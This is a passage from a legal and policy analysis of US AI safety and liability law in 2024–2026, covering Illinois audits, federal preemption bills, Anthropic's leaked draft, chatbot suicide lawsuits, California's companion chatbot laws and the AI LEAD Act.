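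The California committee quotes Anthropic's 2024 argument that some form of outside testing would eventually become a legal requirement. In June 2026, after SB 315 had passed, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for going "beyond transparency" to mandatory testing, with power to block a model's release on safety grounds. That would go further than the Illinois law.

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6. The Springfield Business Journal quotes him blaming special interests that profit from having no regulation for Congress's failure to pass a similar law.

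### How the audits work

The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that some duties, including the audit, start a year later. From 2028, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. The developer pays the auditor but cannot make the fee depend on the result.

The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. For security, the company can require the auditor to read the documents on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. The report must state whether the company has substantially complied with the law's rules on frameworks and disclosure, describe any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, which it must also send to the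 state. It must keep the full version for as long as the model is in use, plus five years.

The auditor checks whether a company did what it promised and whether its public statements were misleading, but the law does not require the auditor to judge whether the promises were adequate or the model is safe. A company with a weak framework can therefore pass every year, while one that promised more and fell slightly short will have its failure published. The SB 3261 audit would have been somewhat harder to pass with a weak plan, because the plan itself had to meet a standard.

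Audits should still make broken promises easier to detect. In the earlier example, a company that skipped a promised $1 million precaution faced a $1 million fine with a one-in-four chance of detection, for an expected cost of $250,000. If an audit raised the chance of detection to nine in ten, the expected cost would be $900,000, still slightly less than the precaution. For a repeat violation, the maximum fine is $3 million, so the expected cost would be $2.7 million and the company would buy the precaution. Fines alone therefore give a company little reason to keep an expensive promise until the state has penalized it once.

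Lawsuits could add to that incentive. If an auditor reports that a company ignored its own safeguards and the model later injures people, lawyers for the injured will cite the report as evidence of negligence. They could also ask a court to order the company to release the unredacted version, which it is required to keep. Under SB 3444, the same report would have helped them only if it showed recklessness or a failure to meet the bill's conditions.

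Developers may eventually be able to follow federal rules instead of the Illinois act. The state can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to the whole act, but only if the federal document requires independent audits at least equivalent to the state's.

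## 2025 to 2026: preemption and the federal bills

Illinois officials can choose to accept federal rules in place of their own, but Congress can also preempt state law without their consent. Companies had been asking for preemption since the fight over SB 1047. Preemption is a liability term, because a federal statute can end injured people's state-law claims without replacing them, though politicians usually discuss it as a question of which government should write the rules.

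### How a preemption clause can bar a lawsuit

Many preemption clauses forbid states to impose a "requirement" of their own. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), the Supreme Court considered whether that word covers a jury's award of damages. Federal law prescribed the warning on cigarette packs and barred any state "requirement or prohibition" based on smoking and health in cigarette advertising. Six justices agreed that the phrase covered lawsuits, because the threat of damages controls a company's conduct much as a regulation does. The family of Rose Cipollone, a smoker who died of lung cancer, therefore could not argue that advertisements after 1969 should have carried stronger warnings, though they could still sue over fraud and broken promises.

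*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst in a patient's coronary artery. The Food and Drug Administration had approved the device after a detailed review, and federal law barred state requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. The Court held 8 to 1 that this law preempted the patient's negligence and strict liability claims. Justice Scalia reasoned that a jury sees the patient a device injured but not the patients it helped. Congress had not created a federal claim to replace the preempted state claims.

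Small differences in wording can reverse the result. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a boat propeller had killed a woman who fell overboard, and the federal boating statute barred any differing state "law or regulation". The Court unanimously allowed her husband's suit because that phrase most naturally means statutes and rules rather than verdicts. The statute also had a savings clause for common-law claims, which are based on judge-made law.

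A savings clause does not protect every tort suit from preemption. Alexis Geier crashed a 1987 Honda that had no airbag and argued that it should have had one. The federal car safety statute provided that meeting a federal standard did not exempt anyone from liability "under common law." In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court agreed that this clause generally preserved tort suits. But five justices ruled against her because regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint, and a verdict requiring airbags would have removed that choice.

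### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill, by 215 to 214, with a clause that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws regulating AI models and systems. States could still have enforced general laws that treated AI like comparable technology. The clause listed "civil liability" among the requirements that states could not impose specifically on AI, so a state could not have written a special liability rule for AI developers. It set no federal safety rules in exchange.

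The Senate could pass the budget bill by a simple majority, but only if its provisions concerned federal money. Senator Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore turned the moratorium into a condition on broadband and AI funding. Lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta pressed senators to keep it, the Financial Times reported. That March, OpenAI had asked the White House to relieve developers of state AI rules if they cooperated voluntarily with the federal government.

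Opponents of the moratorium included forty state attorneys general from both parties, 260 state legislators, seventeen Republican governors, child-safety groups and unions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also opposed it, calling it "far too blunt an instrument" in the New York Times and proposing a federal transparency rule.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, briefly accepted a compromise that cut the moratorium to five years. It exempted child-safety laws and laws like Tennessee's protection for musicians' voices, but only if they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Critics pointed out that companies could use this condition to challenge almost any exempted law, and Blackburn withdrew her support within a day. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to delete the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis opposed.

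That vote overstates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted to delete the clause after the compromise fell through, and the bill's managers wanted to finish before July 4. Still, the outcome shows that governors and state officials can defeat a well-funded industry coalition when a bill threatens their own powers. They did not face Olson's problem of organizing scattered individuals, because they already held office and had staff.

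### The defense bill and the executive order

House Republican leaders tried again to preempt state AI laws in November 2025, this time through the annual defense bill. President Trump publicly supported a single federal standard. Thirty-six attorneys general wrote in opposition to the plan, and some Republicans, including Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, attacked it. In early December, Majority Leader Steve Scalise conceded that the defense bill was the wrong place for it.

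Trump signed an executive order on December 11, 2025. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised him on AI, had championed it. A president cannot override state statutes by order, so the order put pressure on states instead. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, directed the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with such laws. It also called for draft legislation to preempt conflicting state laws, with exceptions that included child safety and states' own purchases of AI. The House bill of July 2026 included both exceptions.

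### Two House drafts in two months

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Unlike the moratorium, it proposed a set of federal duties. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI."

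In July, Obernolte introduced a revised version of the part on frontier models as H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

| Term | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July |
|---|---|---|
| Barred state laws | Any law "specifically regulating the development" of a model | Obligations on developers about disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting |
| Length of the bar | Three years | No end date |
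| Common-law suits | Expressly preserved | Not mentioned, but general laws preserved |
| Who needs a licensed verifier | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Verifier finds an imminent catastrophe | Tells attorneys general within seven days | Tells the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours |
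| Verifiers' immunity | Lapses after three years | No end date |
| Whistleblowers | Protected, with double back pay | No provision |

The June draft would have barred more kinds of state law than the FRONTIER Act would. It defined development as everything a developer does to a model before release, including deciding whether the model is safe enough to release. A state could have regulated a model after release, but it could not have enforced a release ban like the one New York passed in 2025. The FRONTIER Act's preemption would be permanent, so public-interest groups would need a new law to restore the states' powers. A three-year limit would have required the companies to return to Congress for an extension, which would have given those groups a chance to ask for more.

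### Enforcement and emergency orders

Under the FRONTIER Act, developers that had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI during the past three years would have to publish and follow a safety framework. An outside auditor would check their compliance every year. The largest developers would also need a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) to judge, at least every six months, whether their safeguards were adequate, which the state audit in Illinois does not assess.

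Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, an expected loss of $10 billion, would pass if its developer could credibly predict $20 billion in benefits. Developers have an incentive to predict large benefits, and the people who receive them may not be the ones who bear the risk. The bill does not require a company to adopt its verifier's recommendations, although the Commerce Department could write rules on when correction becomes mandatory.

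Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, and every day counts as a separate violation. In the earlier example, a company that skips a promised $1 million precaution has a one-in-four chance of getting caught. If the violation lasts 30 days, the maximum penalty is $30 million and the expected cost is up to $7.5 million, compared with $250,000 under California's law, so the company buys the precaution.

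The US Attorney General can sue for these penalties and for court orders requiring compliance. State attorneys general who opt in to the system can sue too, but they must normally give notice first. If the US Attorney General sues over the same violations, the state's case must wait, and it resumes only if the federal case ends without a binding decision on the merits. A small federal settlement could therefore leave a state with nothing to pursue.

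The bill's strongest form of pre-harm enforcement is the emergency order. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The procedure has several steps:

- The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order, which takes effect when the developer receives it. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
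- The developer has ten days to request a hearing, where the Secretary must show adequate evidence.
- The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. A final order, which needs a written finding, lasts 90 days and can be renewed.
- A federal court in Washington, D.C., can review a final order but, apart from constitutional claims, not a provisional one. It can set a final order aside only on limited grounds, for example because it is arbitrary.

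Disobeying an order costs up to $10 million per day, and a person who willfully disobeys faces up to ten years in prison. The procedure also protects developers, because no other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through this process.

### What Section 9 would take from the states

Section 9 bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers on three subjects: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and reporting safety incidents to government. These subjects cover most of the laws that California, New York and Illinois passed in 2025 and 2026. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether existing laws are covered, but states also could not "enforce" preempted rules, which suggests that existing laws would be preempted too.

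The bill then lists four kinds of law that states may keep or adopt:

- General laws that do not target AI developers.
- Rules for the businesses and people who deploy or use AI systems, as long as they put no duties on developers about how they build, test or release models.
- Laws protecting minors, for example on age checks or content that encourages self-harm.
- Rules on the state government's own purchase and use of AI.

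The three subjects do not clearly stop a state from making developers strictly liable for catastrophes or banning the release of an unreasonably dangerous model, because such laws regulate conduct rather than disclosure, audits or reports. Developers would argue that the second exception permits rules for users only if they leave model development and release alone, which implies that Congress meant to keep states out of that field. The text supports the states' reading better, but a court could disagree, and the question would remain unsettled until a state passed such a law and defended it.

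### Immunity for the verifiers

Section 5(q) gives a licensed IVO immunity from federal and state claims over a catastrophe caused by a model it assessed. The only exception is a federal suit for death or serious physical injury that the IVO caused by willful misconduct. The plaintiff must show by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than the usual "more likely than not", that the misconduct occurred and caused the harm. The IVO is protected as a matter of law if it followed the bill's requirements and Commerce's rules, guidance and recommendations. The plaintiff cannot demand the IVO's documents until the IVO has had a chance to ask the judge to dismiss the case.

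The bill borrows its definition of willful misconduct from a 2005 law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. The definition requires an intentional wrongful purpose, knowledge that the act had no justification, and disregard of an obvious risk very likely to outweigh any benefit. The June draft also copied the law's requirement that plaintiffs describe misconduct involving a "covered countermeasure administered to or used by the person", although AI verifiers do not administer medical products. The July text dropped that passage.

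Suppose an IVO forgets to test a model for chemical weapons, and the model then helps someone carry out an attack. The victims cannot sue the IVO, because forgetting is careless but not willful. They might win if an employee certified that the tests had been run, knowing that they had not. In either case, a company that lost its factory in the attack could recover nothing from the IVO, because the exception covers only death and physical injury.

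The argument for immunity is that a verifier might earn a few million dollars from an assessment and face billions in claims, so few firms would take the work or find insurance without some protection. The bill replaces lawsuits with licensing. Commerce must revoke a verifier's license if the models it verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. But losing a license is a limited punishment for a firm that has one large client and expects to close anyway. A cap on damages, or compulsory insurance backed by the government as in the nuclear industry, would have left victims some claim.

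### What an injured person could still sue for

The FRONTIER Act differs sharply from Illinois SB 3444 because its immunity covers verifiers and not developers. In the earlier example, managers released a model without a $1 million filter, and someone used the model's instructions to release toxic gas that injured 120 people. The table shows how the July text would apply to the injured people's possible claims.

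| Claim | Likely result under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|
| Negligence suit against the developer for leaving out the filter | Survives, because negligence is general law and safeguards are not one of the three subjects |
| Suit against the developer for failing to warn the public about its test results | Uncertain, because disclosure is a preempted subject |
| Suit for breaking the FRONTIER Act itself | Not provided, since only attorneys general may collect penalties |
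| Negligence suit against the IVO | Barred |
| Willful misconduct suit against the IVO | Allowed in federal court |
| Suit against the attacker | Unaffected, but the attacker probably cannot pay |

The failure-to-warn claim resembles the one that the Cipollone family lost. The bill bars state "requirements" about disclosing test results to "any member of the public", and a verdict for failing to disclose them could count as such a requirement. The survivors would reply that the duty to warn is old, applies to every business and falls within the exception for general laws. They would probably be right, but they would not have needed this argument under the June draft, which explicitly protected common-law remedies.

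Its absence also helps a developer that wants to argue, as Honda did, that a verdict would frustrate a federal purpose. If a licensed IVO had found that the model's benefits outweighed its risks, the company could argue that a jury should not reach the opposite conclusion. The argument has weaknesses, since an IVO is a private firm and in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) the Supreme Court let a patient sue over a drug label that federal regulators had approved. One sentence preserving common-law claims would make the argument much harder to win, though after *Geier* it would not rule the argument out.

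As under the state laws, the survivors could also cite a large developer's breach of its own framework as evidence of negligence.

### Anthropic's draft

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating among congressional offices. Like the FRONTIER Act, it required outside evaluation and preempted state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describe the main differences between the two bills.

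| Term | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | Commerce Secretary, by order | Federal court, if Commerce petitions it |
| Court's role | Reviews a final order on limited grounds | Decides every question "without deference" to Commerce or evaluators |
| Outside evaluators | Need a federal license | Register and certify themselves |
| Standards for evaluators | Commerce writes and updates them | Commerce has no power to write them |
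| State orders to suspend a model over catastrophic risk | Not mentioned | Barred |

Under the draft, the court had to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had explained the SB 1047 amendments for one of that bill's sponsors, objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving a dangerous model in use. He also argued that it would probably be harder for any court to restrict a frontier model under the draft than under existing law. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

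The draft weakened enforcement before harm and apparently left suits after harm unaffected. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, wrote that the text preserved "the role of state common law on liability" and did not absolve companies of responsibility. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of his reply. The draft would therefore have still allowed negligence suits over a gas attack, but it would have stopped a state judge from ordering a developer to suspend the model beforehand. That power matters more if the attack is large enough to bankrupt the company.

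Cimino defended requiring a court's approval as a guard against abuse, and compared it to how the government handles urgent dangers in workplaces and chemical plants. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI policy, answered that workplace safety law lets a judge issue a temporary order without notice, and that losing control of an AI system might be irreversible. He wanted the government to stop a model first and argue afterward.

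Anthropic had reason to fear abuse, since the executive branch had already targeted the company, as Hashim acknowledges. But the critics had the better case on this point, because the FRONTIER Act addresses that fear through a short time limit, a hearing and later review, without making officials win a lawsuit before they can act.

Critics also objected that the draft would make weak rules hard to change. If it passed, states could not strengthen the preempted rules and Commerce could not update them, so any improvement would need another act of Congress. Hashim did think the draft had better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment and AI systems that do AI research.

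Cimino conceded that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it to make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. He also said that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any safety bill that did not limit regulation. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described Anthropic as long seen as the safety-minded lab but now on the defensive.

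Amodei took responsibility in December, according to *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), an article from the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻. He wrote that the preemption clause was too broad and that he had never read the draft, because it was not a serious attempt to pass a bill. For SB 1047, by contrast, he had written several alternative structures and most of the company's letter proposing amendments, and had called the governor. He also described Anthropic's campaigns in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts for laws stronger than SB 53. The leaked draft could have preempted much of what those campaigns sought.

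His explanation is plausible, but it matters less than he suggests. Congressional offices had asked Anthropic for legislative language and received what looked like a complete bill. Staff who borrow wording from such a draft do not know whether the chief executive has read it. Without the leak, outsiders could not have objected to the preemption clause before it reached a sponsor.

### The Senate talks and the White House Accord

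By September 2026, senators including Majority Leader John Thune (R-SD), Cruz and Amy Klobuchar (D-MN) were negotiating their own bill. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on September 10 that they might introduce it as early as the following week.

The Senate draft's central liability term was a duty of care, which would reportedly make companies responsible for designing safe AI products and give federal courts a role (Rozen, 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). The Commerce Secretary might also gain the power to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*). According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the draft would also let the government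 block unsafe models and would override state AI laws.

This duty resembles the negligence standard, but the Senate plan would let an official ask a company to show that it was taking care before anyone was hurt. The danger for injured people comes from combining the duty with preemption. If a statute created a federal duty that only officials could enforce and barred differing state "requirements", companies could cite *Riegel* against private negligence suits. A savings clause would largely settle whether those suits could proceed, so its wording could matter more to the companies than the size of any fine.

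Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, reported that the negotiators disagreed about how far the bill should go. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that by September 29 the talks had stalled and it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the November election. In October Democrats put forward separate plans. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House draft that would make it easier to sue developers, and a framework on catastrophic risk from the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee.

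The same day the Senate talks were reported stalled, Trump and leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 3, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

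The accord gives the companies some of the benefits of a federal standard without its liability terms. A voluntary commitment carries no statutory fine and gives injured people no new right to sue. The accord also cannot preempt state law, because it is not a statute. Congress had enacted none of the federal bills by early December, so New York's and Illinois's laws were still due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Amodei wrote that he would lobby in person in the states and in Washington over the following months.

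## 2024 to 2026: where the right to sue survived or grew

While Congress argued over which state laws to override, families of teenagers who had died by suicide were suing chatbot companies under ordinary tort law. Because of these suits, legislators could point to people who had already lost a child and wanted to hold a company responsible, which the sponsors of SB 1047 could not do.

### The suits against Character.AI and OpenAI

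Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son had died that February after months of conversations with invented characters on the company's service, Character.AI. She argued that the company had sold a defective product. She also sued Google, which had licensed the company's technology and hired its founders.

Character Technologies' main defense was that its chatbots' words were protected speech. On May 21, 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead. According to Faegre Drinker's *California's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act & More Developments* (2025), the surviving claims included product liability and deceptive practices, based on the allegation that the company designed chatbots that misled a minor into believing they were real people. The judge treated the app as a product only for claims about its design, not for claims about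 the ideas its characters expressed.

UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites *Garcia v. Character Technologies* as a sign that courts are beginning to apply product liability to AI. One trial judge's early ruling is weak evidence of that. No higher court will review the ruling, because in January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia, and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas, on undisclosed terms.

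The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in a California court in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicide. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that Adam had misused the product in breach of its terms. That November, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California, some on behalf of adults.

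These cases changed the bargaining before any jury had heard one. A company that might already owe damages for a badly designed chatbot has less to lose from a statute that lets injured users sue. Lawyers who work for a share of the award also had a reason to spend time on legislation. Parents could testify too, and three did so before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in September 2025. That same month, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Google's owner, Alphabet, to hand over information on how they protect children.

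### SB 243 and AB 1064 in California

California's legislature passed two bills that month on companion chatbots, which the law defines as AI systems able to meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. Steve Padilla, a Democratic state senator, wrote SB 243, and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Democrat who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, wrote AB 1064.

The signed version of SB 243, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), forbids a company to run a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including referrals to a crisis line. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the company must say that it isn't one. For users it knows to be minors, the company must give a reminder at least every three hours to take a break and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material.

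Anyone injured because a company broke these rules can sue for a court order, attorney's fees and damages. The damages are the person's actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. An operator that ran for 30 days without a protocol and injured 1,000 users as a result would owe at least $1 million. New York's companion law, which took effect in November 2025, leaves enforcement to the Attorney General, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. The same lapse there would cost the operator at most $450,000, none of which would have to go to the users. Few plaintiffs would sue for $1,000 alone, but class actions and attorney's fees can make small claims worth bringing. For a family that has lost a child, the actual losses matter far more than the minimum.

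An earlier text of the bill also included the right to sue, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee described in the same terms. The right survived amendments that removed much else. According to the California Senate Rules Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the Assembly significantly narrowed the bill's requirements, exempted certain products, deleted outside audits and delayed the start date. Legislators also removed the audits from SB 53 that month, but SB 53 never gave injured people a right to sue.

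The late changes reversed the lobbying. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*, reports that several technology groups initially opposed both bills but came to prefer SB 243. The head of the Chamber of Progress called it "practical, targeted, and workable." The children's media group Common Sense Media, the Tech Oversight Project and the California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics withdrew their support days before the final vote. The pediatricians feared that parents would believe their children were protected when they were not. Two people told Lima-Strong that the amendments were made in consultation with Governor Newsom's office, and Padilla confirmed that he had been working with it.

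| Question | SB 243 as signed | AB 1064 as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Maintain a protocol on suicide and self-harm, and disclose that the chatbot is AI | Do not offer children a chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm, violence or sexual exchanges |
| Who could sue | Anyone injured by a violation | A harmed child, or a parent on the child's behalf |
| Money | Actual losses or $1,000 per violation | Actual losses, plus penalties sought by the Attorney General |
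| Technology groups | Divided | Opposed |
| Child-safety groups | Several withdrew support | Mostly in favor |
| Governor, October 13, 2025 | Signed | Vetoed |

Suppose a 14-year-old tells a chatbot that he wants to die, and it keeps the conversation going instead of discouraging him. What his parents must prove depends on the duty the law places on the company. Under SB 243, they would have to show that the company had no adequate protocol or had broken another of the law's rules, and that this caused the injury. The company could point to its protocol and argue that the law requires it to maintain one, not to guarantee that it always works. Under AB 1064, the parents would have had to show that the chatbot could foreseeably encourage self-harm, that the company offered it to a child anyway, and that he was hurt as a result.

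AB 1064's opponents objected to that breadth. CCIA (2025), writing for a coalition that asked for a veto, thanked legislators for their amendments but complained of vague definitions and "unreasonable knowledge standards." One provision restricted chatbots that put agreeing with the user ahead of accuracy, and a CCIA manager told Lima-Strong that such subjective tests could bring a wave of lawsuits. The American Innovators Network, which had also campaigned against the RAISE Act, ran more than two dozen advertisements warning that AB 1064 would hurt classrooms. It also asked Newsom to veto SB 243, citing "speculative lawsuits" that small companies could not absorb.

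The California Assembly's *AB 1064* (2025) records that Senate amendments had already removed several provisions that raised objections and limited the bill to the most harmful behavior. Newsom still thought it too broad. In his veto message, which Tech Policy Press quotes, he wrote that it might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors using these products. That is a fair reading of the text, since no developer can show that a general chatbot is incapable of saying something harmful. Supporters would answer that a company that can't keep its product from encouraging children to hurt themselves shouldn't sell it to children.

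Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) reports that Newsom promised to develop another bill on children and AI in 2026, building on SB 243. On the day of the veto he signed AB 316. Humanoid Liability, a website about injuries caused by robots and AI, explains that this law stops a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants would have been more tempted to make that argument about the next generation of AI agents. The law doesn't create strict liability, and defendants keep their other defenses.

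### The chatbot bills of 2026 and their exemptions

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes SB 243 as part of a wave of state bills and notes that the bill's right to sue drew attention for its potential damages. That right was still in force in 2026, when Padilla proposed a follow-up bill, SB 300. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of SB 300 listed the right as existing law. Other proposals left enforcement to officials, as Illinois's SB 3261 did for its child safety rules.

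By September 2026, the largest companies were helping draft state AI chatbot safety laws. In *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, McQue (2026) reported for NPR that technology companies were trying to word state rules to exempt some of their key products. The story includes Cynthia Montoya of Colorado, whose daughter Juliana started using chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year.

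SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, for example, excludes chatbots used only for customer service, productivity, research or technical help. It also excludes video-game characters that can't discuss mental health, self-harm or sex, and smart speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to produce an emotional response. Each exclusion has a sensible reason. A parking-garage chatbot, for instance, doesn't need a suicide protocol. But a product outside the definition is exempt from both the duty and the lawsuits, and an argument over what counts as a companion attracts much less notice than an amendment deleting the right to sue. For a company like Google, which sells phones, speakers, games and a general assistant, the definition may be the most valuable liability term in the bill.

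The word "only" limits the exemption for productivity tools. A general assistant that writes spreadsheets but also consoles a lonely teenager isn't used only for productivity, so a plaintiff could argue that the exemption doesn't apply. Companies therefore have good reason to ask for looser wording.

The U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act, a bill on chatbots and children, on April 30, 2026. Senator Hawley, one of its sponsors, said that the richest companies in history were getting by "without a modicum of accountability," according to the Tech Oversight Project.

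### Why chatbot victims did better than catastrophe victims

The most obvious difference is that the chatbot cases had plaintiffs. In Olson's terms, a few families with a very large stake, and lawyers who specialize in such suits, formed a small group that could act for many others. Padilla cited the Florida teenager's death as the reason for his bill. By contrast, a pathogen release that had not yet happened had no victims who could testify.

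Child protection divides the parties less than AI regulation in general does. The failed Senate compromise of 2025, President Trump's executive order and the FRONTIER Act all made some exception for state laws protecting children, so a right to sue under such a law is less exposed to preemption.

A third explanation is that companies tolerated a private right of action where the duty behind it was easy to meet, and defeated the one attached to a demanding duty. SB 243 looked acceptable to part of the industry mainly because AB 1064 was the alternative. New York's chatbot rules, adopted the same year, support this explanation. They did not let users sue under them, so sympathy for victims was not enough by itself. The potential damages also differ. A chatbot company can insure against suits over individual injuries, while a verdict over a mass-casualty attack could destroy a developer.

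Some advocates are trying to extend the stronger terms to catastrophes. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute offered states a model bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm by treating their work as an ultra-hazardous activity, the approach Weil favors. The bill would also create a private right of action, allow class actions, ban forced arbitration and liability waivers, and give people six years to sue after discovering an injury.

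A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute covers product liability. It treats the developer as the manufacturer of its model unless someone else alters the model substantially and unforeseeably. Both bills preserve existing claims. Strict liability would not solve the problem Shavell identified, because a developer cannot pay more than it owns.

### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the broadest federal liability bill on September 29, 2025. U.S. Congress' *AI LEAD Act* (2025) treats AI systems as products and creates a federal claim that injured people, classes of them, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General can all bring. A person suing a developer would have to prove, as more likely than not, one of four things and that it caused the harm:

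- The developer took less than reasonable care in the design. The plaintiff must normally show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, unless the design was manifestly unreasonable.
- The developer gave inadequate warnings about a risk that it knew of or should have foreseen.
- The product did not live up to an express promise.
- The product was defective and unreasonably dangerous when sold or distributed, even if someone misused it, provided that the misuse was reasonably foreseeable. Here the developer's care is no defense.

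The bill's definitions help plaintiffs as much as the claims it allows. Harm includes financial loss, damage to reputation and emotional distress, which negligence law covers only in narrow circumstances. "Design" includes "unexpected skills or behaviors," so a developer could not easily avoid liability by saying that nobody had planned them. If a product violates a safety statute, the court must treat it as defective with respect to the risk the statute addresses. Compliance is only a factor for the court to consider, so the bill offers no safe harbor.

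In the earlier example, a company released a model without a $1 million filter, and an attacker used the model's instructions to injure 120 people with toxic gas. Under the AI LEAD Act, a survivor could point to the filter as the reasonable alternative design. She could also bring the strict claim, using the company's tests to show that the misuse was foreseeable. The company could not defend itself against that claim by showing it had been careful. She would still have to persuade a court that the model was defective and that the attacker's crime did not break the chain of causation.

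If a developer can't pay or is beyond the court's reach, the bill would let a plaintiff recover from the deployer, the company that put the system to use. Otherwise, a deployer would be liable mainly for intentionally misusing the system or for substantially changing it in ways the developer didn't authorize or anticipate. Developers could not use contracts or terms of service to waive these rights. The bill would override state law only where the two conflict, and states could adopt stronger protections, whereas the FRONTIER Act would bar them from doing so on its three subjects.

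The bill is open to several objections. It sets no minimum company size, so it covers a two-person startup as well as OpenAI, and its definition of an AI system includes almost any software that makes predictions, even a spam filter. It would also apply to harm that happened before it became law if the suit came afterward, and developers could fairly complain that they had no chance to prepare.

The test for a defective product also applies as of the time of sale or distribution. UIC Law Library points out that a chatbot that was safe at launch may become harmful after it takes in new data, so a fixed date fits poorly. A plaintiff would probably argue that each update is a new distribution.

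The Senate Judiciary Committee's list of the bill's endorsers includes the American Association for Justice (which represents trial lawyers), parents' groups, Encode, the Social Media Victims Law Center and one AI company, Bria AI. The Tech Justice Law Project (2025) argued that product liability makes companies consider safety throughout design, not only after something goes wrong.

Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* traces part of the text to a model act by the American Legislative Exchange Council, in which conservative state legislators and companies draft bills together. This may explain the alternative-design requirement, which manufacturers have generally favored.

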